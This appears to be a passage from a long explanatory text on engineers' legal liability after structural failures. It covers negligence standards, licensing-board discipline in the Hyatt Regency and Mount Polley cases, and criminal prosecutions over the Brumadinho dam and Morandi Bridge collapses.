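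Peck and Hoch considered two objections. The first is that courts may be unable to tell when the profession has accepted something. Dozens of journals publish on structures, and some of what they print is wrong even though nobody has refuted it. Peck and Hoch conceded this but thought ordinary practice was just as hard to prove. The second objection is that accepted theories change, so the law might punish an engineer for ignoring a theory that later turns out to be false. An engineer might also follow an accepted theory and see the structure collapse. They answered that the same is true of the theories taught to undergraduates, and that a newer theory usually improves on the one it replaces.

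Accepted professional knowledge is sometimes wrong. The profession accepted the welded steel joint that broke in the Northridge earthquake, even though tests that cast doubt on it had been in the open literature for years. An engineer who kept up with accepted knowledge would have specified that joint in good faith. Raising the standard to the third level helps when the profession knows something that the code omits, but it does little when the profession is mistaken or nobody has thought about the problem.

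### A risk that nobody in the field had noticed

The High Court's *199 Knightsbridge Development Ltd v WSP UK Ltd* (2014) concerned the cold water system that the engineering firm WSP had designed for a luxury block of 206 flats in London. Instead of the roof tank used in older buildings, the system had pumps in the basement that pushed water up 18 vertical pipes, called risers, and its valves let no air back in.

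On 15 September 2005 the pumps stopped unexpectedly. Residents kept using water, so the level in the risers fell and left a partial vacuum above it. When staff restarted the pumps, the water shot up with no air to cushion it and stopped abruptly at the first obstacle. A joint came apart on the sixth floor and a copper pipe burst on the eleventh, flooding the building.

A textbook formula gives the pressure rise when moving water stops instantly:

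$$\Delta p = \rho c v,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water, $c$ is the speed of a shock wave in the pipe and $v$ is the speed of the water. The judge put $c$ at about 1,100 metres per second and estimated very roughly that one pump could drive water to the top floor at 12 metres per second. That gives

$$\Delta p = 1000 \times 1100 \times 12 \approx 13 \text{ million pascals},$$

or about 130 bar. A typical joint is designed for about 16 bar. The experts put the pressures that caused the two failures at about 70 and 250 bar.

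WSP's defence was that no leading British firm had recognised this danger before 2005. English courts normally accept such a defence under a rule from a 1957 medical case, *Bolam*. The rule is that a professional is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of colleagues accepts, even if others disagree. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that the practice must have a logical basis.

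The judge accepted WSP's account of the industry but still found that the firm had fallen short. The *Bolam* rule protects a considered choice between possible courses, and there was no sign that anyone had considered this risk and decided it was acceptable. WSP's own expert said that "there was no body of knowledge", but under cross-examination he agreed with each step that led to the flood. A competent engineer should have seen that the water supply might fail, that residents would drain the pipes, that this would leave a partial vacuum and that the pumps would then force water into it. It was also well known that a sudden stop can damage pipes. Peck and Hoch's levels would not have helped the building's owner much, because the profession had no accepted finding about this danger. But the physics was elementary, and WSP only had to combine facts its engineers already knew.

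The judge said he had tried to avoid hindsight. Readers of the case face the same risk, because a chain of four plausible steps is easier to follow after the flood. The firm might have persuaded the judge otherwise with evidence of what its designers had considered. But a fire had destroyed its paper files, and it called neither of the two engineers who had designed the system. One could not be found, and nobody explained why the other was absent.

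The owner still lost, because it could not show that a careful WSP would have prevented the flood. One remedy was a valve that absorbs the surge, but the pump supplier finished testing a suitable one only in about July 2005, and the judge doubted that anyone would have installed it by mid-September. The owner never fitted the valves, even after the flood. The other was a written procedure for refilling the pipes slowly, which would have taken about 20 minutes. On the day of the flood, caterers on the ninth floor were pressing for water before a party, and nobody had asked the men in the plant room whether they would have followed it.

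A claimant has to prove that some precaution available at the time would have worked, which could often be difficult with new technology. If the technology is very new, there may have been no such precaution, and an engineer who should have spotted the danger may owe nothing for the damage.

### The Emley Moor mast

In 1853, an English court said that when a client employs someone on a new kind of work that experience has not yet tested, "failure may be consistent with skill". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered how far this leniency extends in *Independent Broadcasting Authority v EMI Electronics Ltd and BICC Construction Ltd* (1980).

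In 1962 the authority that ran Britain's commercial television transmitters planned three very tall masts. Such masts were normally open steel lattices. In a discussion of *The Design and Construction of Cylindrical Television Masts in Great Britain* (1966), an engineer named Mears explained that the designers chose a closed cylinder of steel plates instead because technicians would need to service the new aerials in all weathers. Steel cables called stays held the cylinder upright. The authority's main contractor, EMI, gave the design and construction of the mast to BICC. The mast at Emley Moor in Yorkshire was 385 metres tall.

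While the work was under way, the authority had trouble with a similar mast. It asked BICC whether this one would be safe and suggested tests. BICC replied that the mast would be fine and that tests were unnecessary, according to LawTeacher's case summary, *IBA v EMI Electronics Ltd* (2018). The mast collapsed on 19 March 1969, about three years after its completion.

People first thought that ice had snapped a stay, but a committee of inquiry later blamed vibration in a steady wind, the Huddersfield Examiner (2009) recalled. Peck and Hoch's account of the court case includes both causes. Wind passing a smooth cylinder throws off eddies, first from one side and then from the other, and each eddy tugs the cylinder sideways. The danger comes when the tugs keep time with the cylinder's own swaying, which happens at a wind speed of about

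$$U = \frac{fD}{0.2},$$

where $f$ is the number of sways per second and $D$ is the diameter. For an illustrative cylinder 3 metres wide that sways once every two seconds, this is 7.5 metres per second, a moderate breeze. A lattice of thin bars does not produce such large, regular eddies. At Emley Moor, ice had also built up unevenly on the stays, so they were already pulling the mast harder on one side than the other.

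The Lords found BICC negligent for failing to consider uneven ice on the mast's stays, even though BICC could say that nobody had built a mast like this in Britain and that the failure lay "beyond the frontiers of knowledge", a phrase Peck and Hoch quote from two English commentators. Lord Edmund-Davies accepted that the company had started without experience to draw on or adequate expert advice. He thought this gave it a duty to identify the problems and think them through before anyone decided whether the mast was practicable. If a substantial danger remained that nobody could remove with reasonable certainty, he thought the right course might be to abandon the project, a possibility BICC's lawyers had treated as unthinkable.

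The Lords did not require BICC to predict exactly how the mast would fail. It would seem harsh to blame a designer for not foreseeing that, when specialists struggled to explain it even with the wreckage in front of them. Eleven months after the collapse, the minister responsible told Parliament that the experts still needed several months of experiments before they could report on the cause (Hansard (1970)). But ice was an ordinary hazard on a Yorkshire moor. Ice falling from the mast worried the village so much that someone built a steel umbrella over the roof of the Methodist church. A designer who expected ice needed only to ask what would happen if one set of stays carried more of it than another.

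The Lords also held that BICC's written assurance was negligent, although they did not treat it as a contractual promise. An engineer who replies to a worried client can therefore be liable for a careless answer as well as for the design. EMI was also liable, under its contract, for the design it had left to BICC. Lord Scarman thought a company that both designs and supplies a mast should have to make it reasonably fit for its known purpose. The case did not depend on this, because BICC had been negligent, but a contractor in that position may well owe a stricter duty than Walijarvi, who sold only a design.

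### A material with no track record

Walls of 3D-printed concrete are built by a machine that lays down thin layers without moulds. The American law firm WSHB notes that buildings made this way have a short history, and that questions remain about cracking, weather resistance, reinforcement and repair. In its view, an engineer must meet the same legal standard as for a brick wall, but has to do more to meet it when a product has little history. How courts would treat a failure is still largely unknown.

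Judging by the cases, the engineer must begin with what is known about concrete generally, because careful colleagues have no settled practice to copy yet. Each layer is placed on one that has begun to harden, so the joint between them may be weak, like the surface along which the Florida footbridge slid. The engineer should therefore ask how strongly the layers resist sliding, and whether the maker left as much time between layers in its samples as the builders will on site. Tests on small pieces in a warm laboratory do not show how a building's walls will hold up in a city with hard winters.

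Full-scale tests are sometimes affordable. Peck and Hoch report that engineers loaded the roof frame of the Gerald R. Ford museum in Michigan before finishing the roof, for $40,000, or 1.3% of the building's cost. They also recommend that an independent engineer analyse every major design in full, rather than just check the arithmetic. If the strength of the printed joints is still uncertain after these steps, the engineer can let an ordinary steel or concrete frame carry the loads. If the developer refuses, the engineer should probably turn the job down, based on Lord Edmund-Davies's reasoning.

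WSHB also advises engineers to involve the owner in the decision, keep a record of their reasons and avoid promising how the product will perform. The record matters more for a new material because the engineer cannot defend the choice as common practice. WSP had this problem when it could not show what its designers had considered.

An owner who wants something new can also agree to bear some of the risk. In the early 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency paid for sewage plants that used innovative methods, and its rules protected the design engineers from liability for the innovative parts unless they were grossly negligent. Peck and Hoch thought other agencies were unlikely to copy this for projects that could seriously endanger the public. An owner's agreement to bear the risk does not protect neighbours who were not party to it.

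### When the experts disagree

Suppose two laboratories find the printed joints sound, and a third finds that they weaken after repeated freezing. Under Peck and Hoch's standard, the third result is still in the open literature, so the engineer would probably not have to act on it. An English court would look more closely at how the engineer decided. An engineer who had read all three reports and had a good reason to discount the third, perhaps because that laboratory used a different concrete mix, would have a strong defence under *Bolam*. The defence would be much weaker if the engineer had never read the third report, even if other engineers would have made the same choice after reading it.

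American courts let each side call experts and leave the jury to decide between them. Peck and Hoch quote a legal scholar who doubted that these experts can say what the profession as a whole finds acceptable, since each gives only a personal opinion. The problem must be worse for a new material, because few people may have worked with it and some of them may work for the manufacturer.

The consequences of being wrong should count as well. If steel bars across the layers would keep the wall standing even if the third laboratory is right, and they add little to the price, it is hard to see why a careful engineer would leave them out. The wider deck that Theodore Condron wanted for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was a similar but far more expensive precaution. Most of the profession agreed with Leon Moisseiff, so a court that applied the ordinary rule would probably have excused him. Under the reasoning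 in the Emley Moor case, he would have found it harder to defend what he did when the similar Bronx-Whitestone Bridge began to move in the wind.

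## How licensing boards discipline engineers after a failure

A licensing board can stop a negligent engineer from practising, whether or not a court makes the engineer pay for the damage. The board acts on behalf of the public, including the people who will use the engineer's next building.

### From complaint to appeal

In Missouri, the licensing board files a complaint with a separate state commission, which hears the evidence and decides whether there are grounds for discipline. If it finds grounds, the board then chooses the sanction, and the engineer can appeal to the courts. The grounds include incompetence, misconduct, gross negligence and dishonesty, according to Judge Smith's opinion in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). The complaint must describe the conduct the board objects to, so that the engineer can prepare a defence,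 but it need not list every act.

In British Columbia, the regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, first investigates the case. If it brings charges, a panel of three engineers hears the witnesses and decides whether each charge is more likely than not to be true. A second hearing sets the penalty, which can be a reprimand, conditions on the licence, a fine, or suspension or loss of the licence. The engineer can also settle by agreeing to a consent order. In the regulator's *Decision and Order of the Discipline Committee on Penalty and Costs* (2022), a panel weighed factors including the gravity of the conduct and the engineer's experience and record, but treated protecting the public as its overriding concern.

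The Missouri court also held that discipline exists to protect the public, not to punish the engineer. This principle helped decide several arguments in the best-known American case.

### The fall of the Hyatt Regency walkways

Two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City on the evening of 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel opened. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186, by the court's count. Federal engineers tested the wreckage, built copies of the parts that had failed, and published their results in the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982).

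Three walkways crossed the lobby. The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one, and the third-floor walkway hung separately to one side. Each rested on three hollow steel beams. Steel rods from the roof passed through holes near the ends of the beams, and a nut and washer under each hole held the beam up.

Let $P$ be the load that one walkway puts on one of these nuts. In the original design, a single rod ran from the roof through both walkways. The nut under each walkway's beam held up only that walkway, so it carried $P$, and the top of the rod carried $2P$.

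The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, had trouble with this arrangement and proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones. One ran from the roof to the upper beam. The other hung from the upper beam, about 10 centimetres to the side, and held up the lower walkway. The nut under the upper beam now had to carry both walkways, a load of $2P$. The force in the rod from the roof was still $2P$, so an engineer who looked only at that rod would have seen no difference.

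The change made a weak connection much worse, as the figures for the upper beam show:

| Connection at the fourth-floor walkway | One long rod, as designed | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 90 kN | 181 kN |
| Minimum strength expected under the code (1.67 times the load) | 151 kN | 302 kN |
| Average strength, estimated from tests | 91 kN | 83 kN |
| Strength as a share of the minimum | 60% | 27% |

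At the most heavily loaded connection, the walkways' own weight came to about 84 kN, slightly more than its estimated strength. The walkways had almost no strength to spare for people. A television crew had filmed them a few minutes before the collapse, and the investigators used the film to estimate that at most 63 people were on the two walkways. That brought the load to about 95 kN, roughly half of what the designers should have allowed for. (The 53% that Peck and Hoch quote is this comparison. The court's opinion gives the connection's strength as 31% of the requirement, but in the federal report that figure is the load at the time of the collapse, divided by the required strength.)

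The original design also did not meet the building code, though the investigators calculated that it would have held the crowd that evening. They found no significant fault in the steel or the workmanship.

### Calculations and reviews that nobody did

G.C.E. International was responsible for all the structural engineering on the hotel. Its president, Jack Gillum, put his seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, did the work under Gillum's supervision and had never designed a similar system.

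Steel fabricators often design the connections between members themselves, and Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design these. But his drawings appeared to show finished connections, and they left out loads that Havens would have needed for the design. They also omitted stiffening plates and specified ordinary steel for rods that needed high-strength steel. Havens assumed that Duncan had already designed the connections.

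When Havens proposed the two rods, Duncan approved the change. An architect asked him whether it was structurally sound, and he said it was, although he had not done the calculations needed to know that. He testified that he had done one of them, but it was not in the firm's records.

Havens then sent its shop drawings for approval. G.C.E.'s procedures called for a detailed check of connections like these, because the failure of any one would bring down a whole walkway. A technician at the firm checked the sizes and materials and asked Duncan about the rods' strength and the change from one rod to two. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept." He did not review the fourth-floor connection or sketch how its parts fitted together, and he and Gillum approved the drawings.

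The firm had another chance during construction, when part of the atrium's roof collapsed because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised that he "would personally look at every connection in the hotel". The firm reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

### What the court decided

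The state commission heard evidence for 27 days and wrote a 442-page decision. The board then revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate. They disputed only five of the commission's 180 findings of fact, so the appeal was mostly about the law.

Gillum argued that he could not be responsible for shop drawings that another company's employees had made after he sealed his own. He had no authority over those employees. The argument has some force, since responsible charge depends on control. But Missouri law made an engineer who sealed any of the plans responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents, which Gillum had not done. His firm was also responsible for reviewing the shop drawings and had the power to reject them.

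The court also upheld discipline against Gillum for Duncan's failures, reasoning that Missouri's statute protects the public by making one named engineer responsible for the work. Gillum had cited cases in which estate agents escaped penalties for their employees' conduct, but the judges said those cases did not involve a similar statute. Gillum was also personally at fault, because he had sealed the drawing without reviewing it or making sure that someone else had.

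Both engineers relied on the custom of leaving connections to the fabricator. The court held that a custom cannot override a statute. An exemption for manufacturers meant that fabricators' employees did not need licences, so accepting the custom could have left no licensed engineer responsible for the connections that held up the walkways. An engineer in Missouri could still let a fabricator design a connection, but remained responsible for the result.

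The engineers also disputed the meaning of gross negligence, which the statute did not define. Courts in Iowa and Wisconsin had treated it as an extreme departure from ordinary care. Oregon courts required a different kind of conduct, bad enough to suggest that the engineer did not care about his obligations or other people. The commission took a similar approach, asking whether the engineers had shown "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". It could infer their state of mind from what they did, and it also considered the danger to life. Smith wrote that carelessness that might be a mere oversight in a safe situation can amount to conscious indifference when many lives depend on the work.

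Duncan vouched for the two rods, and later for the walkways, without having done the work, which is hard to explain as an honest mix-up. If he had only misunderstood who was designing the connections, the finding of indifference would look harsh.

The definition of gross negligence matters because a Missouri board may have no power over lesser mistakes. In *Tendai v. Missouri State Board of Registration*, a later case about a doctor, the state's highest court held that the medical board could discipline him for negligence only if it was gross or repeated.

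The engineers' last major argument was that the rods had not broken, so specifying the wrong steel for them had not caused the collapse. The court replied that a licensing board, unlike a person suing for damages, does not have to prove causation. The engineers had breached their duty by the time the defective design went into the building, and the board could have disciplined them even if the walkways had never fallen. The third-floor walkway, which did not fall, also had a high probability of failing during the building's life.

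The judges reversed one of the commission's findings, that Gillum was guilty of misconduct for his false assurances about the atrium check, because the board's complaint had never charged him with that. They still treated the evidence as a sign of his attitude, and they upheld the revocations.

The commission could reach these conclusions without settling any difficult engineering question. The building code set the loads and the safety margin, and simple arithmetic shows that the second rod doubled the load on the nut. Duncan needed no new knowledge to see that somebody had to work out the connection's strength. The standard steel manual had no ready-made design for it, so he would have had to do this himself, perhaps with a test.

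### Mount Polley: a less settled standard

On 4 August 2014, part of a dam at the Mount Polley copper and gold mine in British Columbia gave way without warning. The dam held back tailings, the wet ground-up rock left after a mine extracts its metal. The mine's owner had been raising the dam in stages since 1996 as the pond behind it filled. The failure released about 21 million cubic metres of tailings and water into nearby waterways.

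An expert panel concluded in January 2015 that the soil under the dam had failed and that the design was the main cause, Water Power Magazine reported. The engineers had used the observational method, which depends on close monitoring during construction. The dam's outer slope rose one metre for every 1.3 metres horizontally. An expert witness knew of no other compacted rockfill tailings dam of similar height that was as steep.

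No code could specify exactly how many holes the engineers needed to drill before relying on the ground to support the dam. When Todd Martin became senior geotechnical engineer in 2011, there was only one deep hole under or near the part of the dam that later failed. It dated from 1989 and could not reliably show whether the ground contained a weak glacial layer, according to Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *In the Matter of the Engineers and Geoscientists Act* (2022). Martin commissioned more deep drilling that year, but he did not recommend drilling from the top of the dam into the soil beneath it.

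Martin settled through mediation by a former justice of the Supreme Court of Canada, avoiding a hearing that might have tested whether a careful engineer would have made the recommendation he omitted. He admitted that the omission was inconsistent with prudent practice and that he had failed to record important observations on site. The regulator classed the failure to keep a record as unprofessional conduct. He agreed to pay a fine of C$25,000 and C$69,000 towards legal costs, according to Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Mount Polley Investigation Concludes; Three Engineers Disciplined*.

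#### The engineer who inherited the dam

Martin left his firm, AMEC, at the end of 2012. AMEC chose Laura Fidel to replace him as engineer of record. She had been licensed for about two years and had never been an engineer of record. The regulator charged her with accepting a job she was not qualified for.

The panel dismissed this charge in Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Determination of the Discipline Committee* (2021). The regulator's expert described the engineer of record as the person who must understand everything about the dam and keep it safe. The panel agreed that Fidel was not qualified by that description. But the expert conceded that nobody in British Columbia had a clear and consistent description of the job in 2013 and 2014. The role did not appear in AMEC's budget. Fidel testified that she had thought her role was to be the firm's main contact with the mine, and the panel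 believed her. One of the three members thought she had broken the ethics code by accepting the job, but he agreed that this was not unprofessional conduct.

Another charge against Fidel concerned her seal. Martin had been responsible for most of the design for the next raise of the dam, and Fidel sealed the drawings after he left. The regulator's guidelines allow an engineer to seal a colleague's work only after a review as thorough as the original preparation would have required. Fidel had helped with the stability analysis, but she had not independently considered the slope or other basic design choices. The panel found her guilty of unprofessional conduct, even though the regulator did not identify any error in the documents. By contrast, Bruce Bird won his case in Missouri, where he had reviewed the whole set of drawings before sealing it.

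The panel also found that Fidel should have visited the dam more than once in her ten months as engineer of record. No rule set the number of visits, but the expert witnesses on both sides agreed that one was too few. AMEC had budgeted for only one visit by her, but the panel noted that a senior colleague's unused travel allowance left room in the budget for more. She had also failed to request reports on water seeping through the dam or to have a qualified engineer assess an unfilled hole at its foot.

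The charge about her qualifications failed largely because no written rule set out what the job required and the experts did not agree on it. The seal charge was based on written rules, and the charge about visits was based on what both experts accepted. This approach protects engineers from standards invented after an accident. It also makes discipline weakest where practice is still unsettled, unless careful engineers can agree on some minimum, such as visiting the dam more than once.

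British Columbia's test for unprofessional conduct was easier to meet than Missouri's test for gross negligence. The panel required a "marked departure" from the conduct expected of a similar engineer, which had to be more than a minor lapse but did not have to amount to gross culpability. The law also allowed discipline for ordinary negligence. As in Missouri, the regulator did not have to prove that the conduct had caused harm, and it never alleged that Fidel's conduct had contributed to the breach.

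#### The firm and the penalties

The panel wrote that Fidel had been "severely let down by her senior colleagues". Stephen Rice, the most prominent of them, had arranged for her to become engineer of record and was supposed to review the work, but he never visited the dam. A separate panel found him guilty of unprofessional conduct for letting a junior engineer take the position, among other failures. He received the maximum fine of $25,000 and agreed to pay $107,500 in legal costs.

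Rice had written in an email that AMEC was the engineer of record. The panel in Fidel's case rejected this, because the licensing system depends on an accountable person. A 2020 international standard for tailings dams nevertheless gives the title to a qualified firm. The regulator could not discipline AMEC as a firm, because it had no authority over firms until a law took effect in 2021. That law set maximum fines of $250,000 for firms and $100,000 for individuals.

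The regulator asked that Fidel be suspended for four months and take three courses on managing tailings. She agreed to the courses but argued that a suspension would serve no purpose. The panel suspended her for two months, weighing the danger that a large dam poses against her inexperience, clean record and the lack of any link to the breach.

### How late discipline comes

Missouri's board filed its complaint two and a half years after the walkways fell. The commission decided the case on 15 November 1985, according to a later brief for the State Board of Registration for the Healing Arts, and the appeal ended in 1988. The Mount Polley cases took longer. The panel in Rice's case reported six years after the breach, in Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Determination of the Discipline Committee* (2020), and Fidel's suspension came in 2022, seven and a half years after the breach. Other cases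 can move faster once the investigators have finished. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Consent Order* (2025) settled a case against the engineer Stephen Ramsay about a year after the investigation report.

When discipline takes several years, it is harder to claim that it protects the public by removing unsafe engineers. By the time the Mount Polley cases ended, Martin and Rice had given up their licences, and Fidel had kept working at the same firm with good references. Fining a retired engineer protects the public only if it makes other engineers more careful.

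Cases like these cannot show how much more careful engineers become. A count of disciplinary cases would also be ambiguous, because a low number could mean good engineering or an inactive board. Comparing failures in licensed and exempt work would be more useful, but the comparison would have to account for other differences between the two kinds of work.

After the breach, the provincial government required every tailings facility to have an engineer of record. The regulator published guidelines on investigating the ground under dams and wrote down the engineer of record's duties, so an engineer offered Fidel's job can now read what it involves before accepting it.

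## When engineers are prosecuted

Only a criminal court can send an engineer to prison, although a licensing board can end the engineer's career. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. In England, Canada and the United States, they must also show conduct much worse than the carelessness that would justify damages in a civil suit. In Italy, ordinary negligence can be enough for a conviction.

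### What prosecutors must prove

The English offence is gross negligence manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. In the leading case, *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist failed to notice that a tube had come off his patient's ventilator during an eye operation, and the patient died. The House of Lords held that a jury must first apply the ordinary law of negligence, asking whether the accused owed the victim a duty of care, breached it and so caused the death. The jury then decides whether, given the risk of death, the breach was "so bad in all the circumstances" that it amounted to a crime. In *R v Misra* (2004), the Court of Appeal rejected the defence argument that this test is circular because it tells jurors to convict if they think the conduct was criminal. But the court confirmed that a risk of serious injury is not enough.

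A later refinement, in *R v Rose* (2017), probably matters more to engineers. An optometrist had not properly examined the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes, where she would have seen signs of a dangerous build-up of fluid. The boy died five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death has to be obvious from what the accused knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have revealed. On this reasoning, an engineer who skips a calculation is not guilty of manslaughter merely because the calculation would have exposed the danger. It is less clear how the rule would apply to someone like Daniel Duncan, who approved the Hyatt walkways without checking their connections. Any engineer knows that a walkway hanging over a lobby can kill people if its connections fail, so a prosecutor could argue that leaving them unchecked posed an obvious risk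 of death.

Canada's Criminal Code defines criminal negligence as "wanton or reckless disregard for the lives or safety of other persons". The courts read this as a marked and substantial departure from what a reasonable person would do. British Columbia's disciplinary panel needed only a marked departure to find Laura Fidel guilty of unprofessional conduct.

American states have their own definitions. In New York, a person who knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, ignores it and kills someone commits manslaughter. A person who kills someone after failing to notice such a risk commits the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide, but only if the failure is a gross deviation from reasonable care. Unlike gross negligence in licensing law, both crimes require a death.

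Italy's penal code punishes anyone who causes a death through negligence, imprudence, lack of skill or a breach of safety rules. A separate offence covers negligently causing a structural collapse that endangers the public. Neither offence requires gross negligence, but the harm must have been foreseeable. Italian civil law is more lenient about technical problems "of special difficulty", for which a professional pays damages only for intent or gross fault. Criminal judges have sometimes drawn on that rule when trying doctors.

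Brazil also punishes negligent homicide, but the basic sentence is only one to three years. Intentional homicide with aggravating factors carries 12 to 30 years, and intent includes accepting the risk of a result one did not want (*dolo eventual*). Brazil has no offence of gross negligence between the two, so after a disaster prosecutors have a strong reason to argue that an engineer accepted the risk of killing people.

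### Brumadinho, 2019

Brazilian prosecutors are making that argument about a document that engineers signed for a dam at the Córrego do Feijão iron mine, near Brumadinho. The mining company Vale had raised the dam in stages from 1976, building each new level partly on the wet waste behind the previous one. It was 86 metres high and had stopped receiving waste by 2016.

Brazilian rules required Vale to file regular declarations, signed by an engineer, that the dam was stable. If no engineer would sign, Vale faced a stoppage at the mine. In 2018, engineers at the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection and certification company, signed the declarations.

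#### The calculation

Engineers judge the stability of a slope by its factor of safety, here the strength of the material along a possible sliding surface divided by the stress pushing it to slide. The strength of loose, wet waste depends on how hard its grains press together, and water between the grains carries some of the weight:

$$s = (\sigma - u)\tan\varphi.$$

Here $s$ is the strength, $\sigma$ is the pressure from the weight above, $u$ is the water pressure and $\varphi$ is the friction angle of the grains. Suppose $\sigma$ is 500 kilopascals (kPa), $u$ is 200 kPa and $\tan\varphi$ is 0.65. The strength is then 195 kPa. If the slope needs 120 kPa to stay up, the factor of safety is about 1.6.

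Loose grains can collapse into a tighter packing when something disturbs them. If the water between them cannot escape fast enough, its pressure jumps. When it reaches 400 kPa in this illustrative example, the strength falls to 65 kPa and the factor of safety to 0.54, and the waste flows like a liquid, which is called liquefaction. An engineer who assumes that water can always drain away will miss this danger, so a careful analysis also includes the factor of safety for waste that cannot drain.

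For that case, TÜV SÜD's 2018 review of the dam gave a factor of 1.09. Vale's own panel of international specialists, convened in 2017, recommended at least 1.3. A slope with a factor of 1.3 can stand even if the engineers have overestimated its strength by 30%, whereas an overestimate of 10% is enough to bring down a slope with a factor of 1.09.

The Brazilian technical standard at the time left the minimum safety factor for undrained waste largely to the engineer's judgement. According to prosecutors, TÜV SÜD's team found support in academic papers for a threshold of 1.05, which the dam passed. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a group that tracks corporate abuses, describes this as switching to a faulty method after the first result was too low. The team also recommended keeping explosions and heavy machines away from the dam to avoid disturbing it. The defence can present this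 advice as careful engineering, while the prosecution can use it to argue that the engineers knew how little it might take to bring the dam down.

#### The pressure to sign

In May 2018 Makoto Namba, a TÜV SÜD engineer, wrote to colleagues that the dam was not reaching 1.3. He said that, strictly speaking, they could not sign the declaration, and that without it the mine would have to stop work immediately. He expected Vale to press them on whether they would sign. He later told police that a Vale manager had asked him whether they would, and that he took the question as a threat to the contract. TÜV SÜD signed in June and again in September.

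Prosecutors say another consultancy, Potamos, had calculated a similarly low safety factor and insisted on 1.3, and that Vale then took the work away from the firm. If so, Vale bypassed an unwilling signer, much as Thiokol's managers did before the Challenger launch.

#### The collapse and its cause

The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, four months after the last declaration. The mud buried the mine's offices and a canteen where workers were having lunch. It killed 270 people and two unborn babies, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), a statement by the claimants' lawyers. Prosecutors count 272 victims.

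Specialists agree that the waste liquefied but disagree about the trigger. Four experts hired by Vale's lawyers reported in December 2019 that the waste had been slowly deforming under its own weight and that heavy rain had weakened it further. They found no significant movement in the monitoring data from before the collapse, so even a diligent inspector might have had no warning. In 2021 a research centre in Barcelona, working for Brazilian federal prosecutors, concluded that drilling on the dam on the day of the collapse could have triggered it. The defence relies on this drilling and calls the collapse unforeseeable, according to Particle.news' *Federal Court Opens Hearings in Brumadinho Dam Collapse Case*.

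The dispute over the trigger may be relevant to who caused the deaths, but it is less relevant to whether anyone should have signed, because a dam with so little reserve strength was vulnerable to either trigger.

#### The trial

The case has moved slowly, partly because of a dispute over which court should hear it. State prosecutors brought the first charges in 2020, but Brazil's Superior Court of Justice annulled them in 2021 and sent the case to the federal courts, according to The Brazilian Report. The case restarted in federal court in early 2023, after an appeal to the Supreme Court.

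Hearings opened on 23 February 2026 and should last until May 2027. The judge will then decide whether to send the case to a jury. The individual defendants at the start were 11 former directors, managers and engineers of Vale and four TÜV SÜD employees, according to Agência Brasil (2026). Both companies are also defendants. Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026) reports that on 7 April 2026 the Superior Court of Justice allowed the case against Fabio Schvartsman, Vale's former chief executive, to resume. Prosecutors argue that he knew of the risks and failed to act.

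Prosecutors in Munich, where TÜV SÜD has its headquarters, have been investigating separately and expect to finish by early 2027. More than 1,400 claimants are suing the company there for 3.2 billion reais, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho case moves forward* (2026).

### What the tailings standard changed

Brazil's mining regulator made the factor of 1.3 binding in 2019. The following year, an association of large mining companies, the UN Environment Programme and a group of institutional investors published the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management. The standard is voluntary, but the association's members have committed to following it.

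The standard requires the firm that acts as engineer of record to name a senior engineer to represent it. A written agreement must give the firm the authority it needs, and there must be a plan for handing over its knowledge if the firm changes. The mining company must also appoint an "accountable executive" who answers directly to the chief executive for the safety of its dams. That executive chooses the engineer of record. The purchasing department may only advise, which should make it harder to pick whoever is cheapest or most willing.

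An independent board reviews the most dangerous dams. Outside specialists also do a full safety review at least every five years. The same contractor cannot do two in a row, so a reviewer has less reason to please the client in the hope of being rehired.

The standard also requires designers to use conservative criteria for any dam that could fail suddenly, whatever might trigger the failure. An engineer following that rule could not justify a low factor of safety by promising to keep explosives away.

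The standard gives an engineer in Namba's position more people to turn to, but the mining company still selects and pays everyone involved and can end the contract.

### The Morandi Bridge

The convictions over the Morandi Bridge in Genoa mainly concern inspection and maintenance. About 200 metres of the motorway bridge fell during a rainstorm on 14 August 2018, killing 43 people. The bridge, which opened in 1967, hung from steel cables encased in concrete, so inspectors could not see whether the steel was rusting.

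Court-appointed experts later examined the cables of the pier that fell. According to Blitz Quotidiano, 68% of the strands in the inner group and 85% of those further out had lost between half and all of their steel cross-section. The motorway operator, Autostrade per l'Italia, said the experts' report suggested that the cables were not the cause.

On 16 July 2026 a court in Genoa convicted 32 of the 57 defendants. Giovanni Castellucci, Autostrade's former chief executive, received 12 years in prison, and its former head of maintenance, Michele Donferri Mitelli, received 11. Antonino Galatà, who had run Spea, the Autostrade subsidiary responsible for inspecting the bridge, received five years and six months. Mauro Coletta, who had supervised motorway operators for the transport ministry, received five years. L'Indipendente's *Crollo del Ponte Morandi* (2026) reports that the court also convicted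 several technical staff of Autostrade and Spea. Savonanews' *Ponte Morandi, tutti i dettagli della sentenza* (2026) reports that the court acquitted 24 defendants of the offences connected with the collapse, and that another defendant had died.

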